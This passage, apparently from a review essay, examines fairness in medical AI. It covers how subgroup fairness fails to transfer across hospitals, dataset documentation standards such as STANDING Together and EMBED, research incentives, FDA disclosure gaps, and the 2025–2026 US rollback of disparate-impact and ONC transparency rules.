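Developers usually measure fairness on patients from the same source as their training data. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024), Yang, Zhang and colleagues, again including Gichoya and Ghassemi, tested whether fairness measured this way holds on data from other sources. They trained most of their models on MIMIC-CXR, a set of 357,167 chest X-rays from Boston. For external testing, they used five other collections: one from Stanford, two from Bethesda, one from Alicante in Spain and one from Hanoi.

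Each model had one of four tasks: detecting an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung, or the absence of any finding. The team combined these tasks with four attributes (age, sex, race, and sex and race together), six training methods, 12 settings and three random starts to produce 3,456 models. They defined the fairness gap as the difference between groups in the rate of errors that leave a sick patient untreated. For the three diseases, that error is a missed case, and for "no finding" it is a false positive, because the model has labelled a sick patient healthy.

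On the Boston data, ordinary training produced gaps as large as 30 percentage points between age groups. For enlarged hearts, the rate of missed cases differed by about 20 points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. Several corrective methods closed this gap with little change in AUROC. Some give more weight to neglected groups during training, and others penalise the model if its internal features reveal a patient's group.

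Accuracy carried over well to the outside data, but fairness often did not. For each of the 16 combinations of task and attribute, the team checked whether the models with smaller gaps in Boston also had smaller gaps on the outside data. The correlation was 0.98 for fluid around the lungs and age, but −0.50 for collapsed lungs and the combination of sex and race, where models that looked fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Five of the 16 correlations were negative and three more were positive but weak. So in half the cases, fairness results from the developer's data would have been little help to a hospital choosing a model, or would have been misleading.

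Distribution shift can hurt one group more than another. One model trained on the Stanford images misclassified sick women and sick men as healthy at almost the same rate. On the Boston images, that error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points.

Yang and colleagues suggest choosing models whose internal features contain the least information about patients' demographics. Across 42 combinations of outside dataset, task and attribute, these models had smaller fairness gaps on average than the models that had looked fairest in Boston. Developers can apply this rule without outside data, but it doesn't guarantee a fair model, so a hospital would still need to check the model on its own patients. The evidence is thinner for race than for age or sex, because only the Boston and Stanford collections recorded race.

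The study also confirms that the measures conflict in practice. For the "no finding" task, models with smaller gaps in error rates had larger gaps in calibration, and the correlation between the two was −0.85 for age.

### Objections to fairness metrics

McCradden, Joshi and colleagues, in *When Your Only Tool Is A Hammer*, argued in 2020 that a technical fix can make a model look objective while patients go on receiving unequal care. Biology, prejudice and poor access to care all contribute to differences between groups, and nobody can fully separate them. If a developer forces predictions to be equal, they may no longer match reality. If the model in the worked example had to flag 17% of each group, Group A would get 170 flags for its 200 ill patients. The fairness report would show perfect equality even though at least 30 ill people in Group A were not flagged.

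This is a strong argument against altering a model just to improve its score, but a much weaker one against measurement. McCradden and colleagues themselves call the methods valuable for highlighting inequalities. *Predictably unequal*, a paper from the same year, argues that handing the decision back to a human only obscures the unfairness, whereas a formal prediction can be scrutinised.

Bærøe's *Can medical algorithms be fair?* (2022) raises a broader objection, concluding that fairness in machine learning depends on wider questions of justice in health research and that the concept needs more analytical work. This is plainly right about access to care, at least. Someone who never reaches a hospital is not in its records, so they can't be counted as a false negative. No metric in the worked example would change if half the ill people in group B had been unable to see a doctor.

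Hospitals are choosing models now and can't wait for philosophers to agree on what fairness means. Hoche and colleagues propose a procedure in which developers identify likely sources of bias, choose and justify a metric, state what they are trying to achieve, and document the gaps they leave. Their own model, which warns of circulatory failure in intensive care, was trained on Swiss data with no record of ethnicity or socioeconomic status. They could not test for those biases, and they wrote that anyone using the model has to take this into account. Matos and colleagues also want patients, clinicians and carers to help define fairness. These proposals don't resolve the ethical dilemmas, but they do produce a written decision that others can challenge.

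Grote and Keeling defend models that work better for disadvantaged groups, and their main example is a model that estimates knee pain from X-rays. The standard grading system was developed in the 1960s from a white British population, and it accounts for little of the extra pain that Black patients in the United States report. A model trained to predict the pain reported by a diverse group of American patients accounted for much more of it. Grote and Keeling suppose, for the sake of argument, that this model is more accurate for Black patients than for white ones. In their view, a patient has a complaint only if the doctor's final decision, made with the model's help, is unfair.

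That seems right in principle, and a rule that banned such a model would be hard to defend. But it is hard to know whether doctors will correct the model's weaknesses or add to them. Grote and Keeling cite a criminal justice experiment in which people who saw an algorithm's risk assessment adjusted it upwards for Black defendants and downwards for white ones, and they know of no equivalent study in healthcare. Hoche and colleagues are stricter, holding that gaps deserve ethical attention even when they favour a disadvantaged group. A hospital could respect both positions by examining the gap and keeping the model if it helps to correct an old injustice.

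The most awkward objection is that a model can achieve equality by performing worse for one group without improving for any other. Suppose a model catches 90% of ill patients in one group and 70% in another. A developer could discard some of the first group's alerts at random until the model caught only 70% of ill patients in both groups, which would close the gap without helping anyone. Yang and colleagues concede that enforcing equalised odds often has this levelling-down effect. Their Boston results show that it isn't inevitable, since AUROC held up even for the worst-served group. However, the fairer models did worse on some other performance measures.

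One remedy is for developers to choose the version of the model that is best for the worst-off group, an approach that Hoche and colleagues discuss and philosophers call the maximin principle. Discarding good alerts from the other group would then achieve nothing. Matos and colleagues similarly prefer a minimum acceptable performance for every group to equality regardless of the consequences. They point out that AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.80 are the same distance apart as 0.70 and 0.60 but may have very different clinical implications. A hospital might reasonably accept a model with the first pair of scores and reject one with the second for all patients.

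A minimum standard also has problems. Someone has to set it, and a small group can fall below it by chance. A group that meets it may still benefit less than others, and the difference can grow. Matos and colleagues describe a study of American veterans' hospitals that followed a model for predicting pneumonia after surgery. The model was built on data from 2013, and over the next ten years its accuracy fell more for Black patients than for white patients, which a single check at the start would have missed.

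## Data, research incentives and regulation

A hospital that wants to track a model's accuracy for each patient group over ten years needs records of who belongs to which group, and a vendor willing to explain the model. Developers control little of this. The 2021 call therefore depends heavily on the people who assemble datasets, fund and publish research, buy the software, and regulate it.

### Documenting health data

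*Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) sets out 29 recommendations known as STANDING Together. Eighteen are for people who build datasets and 11 are for those who use them to develop or test AI. Ghassemi and Gichoya are co-authors, as is Xiaoxuan Liu, who led the CONSORT-AI guideline.

Dataset builders should describe where the data came from, how they sampled it and what they told patients about its use. They should list the groups in the data, name any that are missing and explain why. Patients should report their own race, gender and similar attributes wherever possible, and the documentation should give the share of entries marked "unknown" or "other".

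Six recommendations deal with sources of bias. Builders should report, for instance, whether some groups have more missing data, whether a device measures some patients less accurately, and whether their data collection excluded anyone. They should also flag labels at high risk of bias. Alderman and colleagues give the example of healthcare cost used as a proxy for need. If the data behind the algorithm Obermeyer studied had come with such a warning, its developers would have seen it before training the algorithm.

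Dataset users should decide before testing which groups the tool might put at risk. They should then report performance for each of those groups, with the uncertainty, and search the remaining data for unexpected gaps. They should also explain any use of sensitive attributes and plan how to monitor and reduce the risks they find. The programme began with funding to study race and ethnicity, but its members decided against a fixed list of attributes because some, such as caste, matter only in some countries. This partly answers Mahamadou and colleagues' complaint about relying on legally protected groups.

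Privacy limits what documentation can achieve. In some countries a record of someone's sexual orientation could lead to imprisonment, so Alderman and colleagues advise dataset builders to publish group totals when individual records would endanger people. That advice is surely right, but researchers can't use those totals to calculate a model's error rate for gay patients.

The recommendations have broad support, though the online voting was a weak test of that support. An item was dropped only if at least 75% of respondents voted to exclude it, and no item met that threshold. Alderman and colleagues acknowledge that tired respondents may simply accept most items. A meeting of 26 people then required 70% support for each item and removed three. Neither stage measured whether better documentation leads to fairer models.

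STANDING Together is also voluntary, though funders and regulators could make it compulsory. A team that cannot meet a recommendation is asked only to explain why. Alderman and colleagues want funders to pay for the extra work, which small teams may struggle to afford.

Software can do some of the checking. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* (2026) describes G-AUDIT, which researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) built to find risky patterns in a dataset before anyone trains a model on it. In a set of images, the attributes most likely to cause bias were image height, image width and year of collection. In a set of health records, clinical specialty was a greater risk than sex or race for several tasks.

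Such technical quirks can still harm particular patients. Photographs from a cancer clinic often include a ruler, so a model may learn to treat rulers as a sign of cancer and then fail on patients who send in smartphone pictures without one. But an audit for such problems can only examine attributes that somebody recorded.

### A breast imaging dataset from Emory

Documentation can reveal that a group's data is missing, but someone still has to collect it. In *The EMory BrEast imaging Dataset (EMBED)* (2022), Jeong, Vey and colleagues, including Gichoya, tried to do this for African American women, who usually have worse outcomes from breast cancer and rarely appear in mammogram collections. They gathered mammograms dating from 2013 to 2020 from four Emory hospitals, including a large inner-city hospital and two community hospitals.

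EMBED contains 364,896 examinations of about 116,000 women, of whom 41.6% are African American and 38.9% White. The team linked the images to biopsy and surgery results, so developers can train a model on confirmed disease instead of a radiologist's opinion. The dataset also records insurance status.

The dataset is much less useful for smaller groups. Only 308 of the women are American Indian or Alaska Native. Across the whole dataset, 3.2% of patients had cancer, so about ten of those 308 women would probably have it, far too few to measure how often a model misses the disease. Ethnicity is unknown for 18.5% of patients.

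Researchers without access to the full dataset have even fewer cases to work with. *Mammo-AGE*, a study that estimates breast age from mammograms, notes that the open release on Amazon's cloud service contains 20% of EMBED. A researcher with only that release could expect to find about two cancers among American Indian and Alaska Native women. All four hospitals also belong to one health system, so a model that is fair on EMBED still needs testing elsewhere.

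The same group later assembled a collection of knee X-rays, described in *Emory Knee Radiograph Dataset* (Price, Adleberg and colleagues, 2024). It has 503,261 images from 83,011 patients, 40% of them African American, and includes patients' reported pain scores. The knee model that Grote and Keeling defend was trained on labels of this kind.

### What researchers gain from fairness work

Building a dataset like EMBED takes years and may help a researcher's career less than developing a new algorithm. In a 2024 paper on research incentives, Balagopalan and colleagues observe that conference papers about creating datasets are rare, and that researchers repeatedly use a few public collections from large institutions in wealthy places. They want universities and funders to count dataset work in hiring, promotion and grants.

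Besides issuing checklists, journals can give researchers a reason to work on fairness by publishing that work. BMJ Health and Care Informatics followed the 2021 commentary with a special issue, and Gichoya, Celi and two co-authors wrote its editorial in June 2022. They had asked for practical ways to reduce bias or to build algorithms that actively lessen inequality. The eight papers included a test of how well liver disease models worked for each sex, a method for correcting unequal predictions of suicide, and a proposal for a platform to evaluate algorithms' accuracy and equity.

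"Equity in essence" advises that algorithms should predict an outcome "as if the world were fair". This makes sense for a label like cost, because a model that estimated what Black patients' care would have cost if they had equal access to it would have come closer to their needs. The advice could be dangerous when the label is illness itself. If poverty has given one group more heart disease, a model that predicts the rate they would have had in a fair world will underestimate their risk, and they may miss out on treatment. A developer has to know whether a label records how ill patients were or how the health system treated them.

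Balagopalan and colleagues, who include Celi, Gichoya and McCoy, distinguish machine learning *on* healthcare data, where medicine is a source of interesting technical problems, from machine learning *for* healthcare, which starts with a clinical need. Their main example is COVID-19, for which researchers published several hundred predictive models, but only a handful were promising enough for use in clinics.

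They attribute much of this to incentives. Conference reviewers favour original methods, and grants tend to go to the same kind of work. Checking a model at another hospital, connecting it to the hospital's software and maintaining it for years bring much less credit, and may take longer than a doctorate or a junior academic's contract allows. Fairness suffers in the same way. Balagopalan and colleagues complain that equity analyses are often cursory and end up in supplementary tables, where Gichoya and colleagues had found one guideline's treatment of equity in 2021.

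"Equity in essence" is a narrative review and does not measure how much any of these incentives matters. The pandemic is also an imperfect example, because researchers were working in a hurry with poor data. But the paper's account of incentives explains why good intentions and long checklists might change little.

They make four recommendations on fairness:

- The field should agree on definitions of fairness, covering both procedures and outcomes.
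- Every project should include a subgroup analysis, and researchers should discuss and try to remedy the gaps they find.
- Projects should meet explicit standards, including a maximum permissible difference in performance between demographic groups.
- Developers should build fairness constraints into training and not correct the model afterwards.

Subgroup analysis is the easiest of these to adopt, and TRIPOD+AI recommended it the same month. Agreed definitions seem a long way off, since Matos and colleagues found 62 fairness metrics a year later.

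A maximum gap between groups would give reviewers a firm limit to enforce, but only large studies could show that a model met it. If a model misses about 10% of ill patients, a team needs about 140 ill patients in each group to estimate that rate to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, and about 860 to estimate it to within two. Unless the rule also sets a minimum standard for every group, developers could meet the limit by making the model worse for the groups it serves best.

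Training constraints are the most doubtful of the four. Yang and colleagues used such methods to close gaps on Boston X-rays, but the gaps often reappeared at other hospitals. Alderman and colleagues decline to endorse fairness methods because researchers are still investigating whether they are valid. Gichoya co-wrote both papers.

Balagopalan and colleagues end with four challenges the field could use to judge itself. A model in an American urban hospital should identify high-risk pregnancies, recommend interventions and cut the gap in maternal mortality between Black and white women by at least half. A model that predicts patients' deterioration should keep at least 95% of its original performance and effect on deaths in every demographic group for ten years. A chest X-ray model should have a significant clinical impact across three countries in sub-Saharan Africa. A "second opinion" language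 model should be useful to more than 90% of doctors in health systems serving very different populations.

The first challenge is admirable because a team would have to improve women's care, not just make accurate predictions, to meet it. But it would be hard to verify in one hospital. At 50 deaths per 100,000 births, roughly the recent national rate for Black women, a hospital with 4,000 births a year to Black mothers would average two deaths a year, so the gap could halve or double by chance. Researchers would have to pool data from many hospitals or count severe complications, which are more common than deaths. The ten-year challenge is more practical for a single hospital, and it would have exposed the slow decline in the veterans' pneumonia model.

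### What companies disclose about their devices

Academic incentives have little influence on companies, which need FDA permission to sell most medical AI in the United States. In *Health Disparities and Reporting Gaps in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Enabled Medical Devices*, Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues (2024) read the FDA's public summaries for 692 AI devices authorised between 1995 and 2023. Roxana Daneshjou, who had tested the skin-cancer algorithms, was one of the senior authors.

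| Information in the public summary | Devices out of 692 |
|---|---|
| Race or ethnicity of tested or intended users | 25 (3.6%) |
| Their socioeconomic status | 6 (0.9%) |
| Their age | 134 (19.4%) |
| Detailed results of performance studies | 319 (46.1%) |
| Link to a scientific publication on safety and efficacy | 13 (1.9%) |

Disclosure of race was rare even among newer devices. The FDA authorised 370 of the 692 devices from 2021 onwards, and if all 25 disclosures came from those years, the rate would still be under 7%. More than three-quarters of the 692 were for radiology, where models can detect a patient's race from the images alone.

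The study shows how little a hospital can learn from the public summaries. These are shorter than the companies' full applications, and the FDA may have seen more than it published, so the study does not establish that companies tested their devices on the wrong patients. With so few links to published studies, the summaries would also seldom lead a buyer to a paper that had gone through a journal's fairness checklist.

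### Federal rules and funding in late 2026

A May 2024 rule from the US health department bars hospitals from discriminating through the tools they use to support patient care, whether these are AI models or simple scoring charts. The rule implements Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in federally funded health programmes. Since May 2025 hospitals have also had to make reasonable efforts to find tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one.

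That search would have missed the algorithm Obermeyer studied because race was not among its inputs. A regulator would probably have to rely on the algorithm's results to call it discriminatory. The relevant legal concept is disparate impact, under which a neutral-looking policy can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms one group without good reason.

The department has now abandoned that idea under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bans racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) examines the final rule and its possible consequences for health disparities. The change follows an April 2025 executive order in which President Trump argued that disparate-impact liability pushes institutions to consider race to avoid lawsuits, and so conflicts with treating people equally as individuals.

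The end of disparate impact under Title VI does not by itself repeal the decision-tool duty under Section 1557, which is a separate law. But Section 1557 takes its ban on racial discrimination from Title VI, so the change probably makes it harder to challenge a tool that ignores race but still disadvantages Black patients. It is uncertain how much force the duty retains.

Doctors have been reconsidering race as an input for their own reasons. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that a growing number of medical specialties and institutions have moved away from race-based tools. Dropping some of those tools was justified, but with less legal pressure to examine results, a hospital might delete the race field and do nothing more, even though the glaucoma and diabetes models were fairer or more useful with sensitive attributes included.

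The federal transparency rule for predictive software is also about to shrink. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the health department, certifies electronic health record systems. Since January 2025, certified software that offers a predictive tool has had to give users 31 pieces of information about the tool (Nonalgorithmic, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?*, 2026). These include who built and paid for it, which patients it is for, what data it was trained on, how well it performs and its known risks. Some concern fairness directly, such as the developer's approach to reducing bias. Developers have also had to manage the tool's risks.

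ONC removed both requirements in its HTI-5 final rule, published on 28 October 2026. Most of the rule takes effect 60 days later. ONC's stated reasons were to reduce burden, give developers and healthcare providers more flexibility, and support innovation (*Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, 2026). The disclosures, which *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) calls AI model cards, were one part of a much larger cut. The rule removed 14 certification criteria and revised seven, according to *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026).

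Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, reports that ONC had scaled back its December 2025 proposal considerably and expects the rule to save about $1.5 billion in compliance costs. That figure covers the whole rule, so it is a poor guide to what the AI disclosures cost. Developers had already compiled the information for their existing tools, and updating it should cost less than producing it did. A better argument for removing the disclosures would be that hospitals were not using them, but in that case it might have been more sensible to shorten the list.

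Federal support for equity research has weakened as well. In 2024 Balagopalan and colleagues cited National Institutes of Health (NIH) programmes, such as AIM-AHEAD and Bridge2AI, that aimed to expand health data science across the country. In 2025 the NIH cancelled many grants on health disparities and diversity. It told researchers that the work no longer fitted its priorities and described equity objectives as vague and unscientific. A federal judge ruled against the cancellations that June, but in August the Supreme Court let the agency withhold the money while the case continued.

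Cutting research funding may do more lasting damage than removing the disclosure rule. A later administration could restore the rule's 31 items within a year or two, but it could not recover the data that cancelled studies would have collected.

### What hospitals can still require

Because the law guarantees hospitals less information, they have to ask for more themselves. Many were not checking for bias even before the federal retreat. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of hospital AI and American regulation, brings together several surveys. In one, 51.4% of hospitals had no procedure for assessing bias. In another, 70.7% of hospitals that had adopted AI assessed its accuracy, but only 56.9% assessed bias. A third found that only 44% checked locally for bias, although they used models from the vendor of their record system. The local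 check matters most because fairness transfers poorly between hospitals.

*Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias* (Runquist, November 2026) is addressed to the executives who decide what to buy. The four imperatives are to set up oversight before deployment, demand transparency from vendors, build equity into clinical work, and make disparities visible. In the May preprint, *Four Imperatives for Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Healthcare AI*, Runquist had called health system leaders the most consequential actors in deciding whether AI narrows racial disparities. In the published version, Runquist instead credits them with the most direct leverage, which is easier to defend.

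Runquist provides a checklist for auditing a product's equity before purchase, sample contract clauses, and criteria for deciding when a model should keep race or ancestry as a variable. A hospital could use a contract to demand much of what ONC will no longer require, including performance results by patient group, and refuse to buy without it. Runquist also assigns particular decisions to particular leadership roles, which McCoy and colleagues' 2020 table did not do. This is real progress towards making someone accountable if the duty is neglected.

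Contracts are an uneven substitute for regulation, however. A large hospital group can make demands that vendors take seriously, while a rural clinic whose model came bundled with its record system may have no one to assess the vendor's answers. Runquist proposes a tiered approach for small hospitals and for the "safety-net" hospitals that treat many poor and uninsured patients. These hospitals probably have the least bargaining power, and their patients are often missing from the training data.
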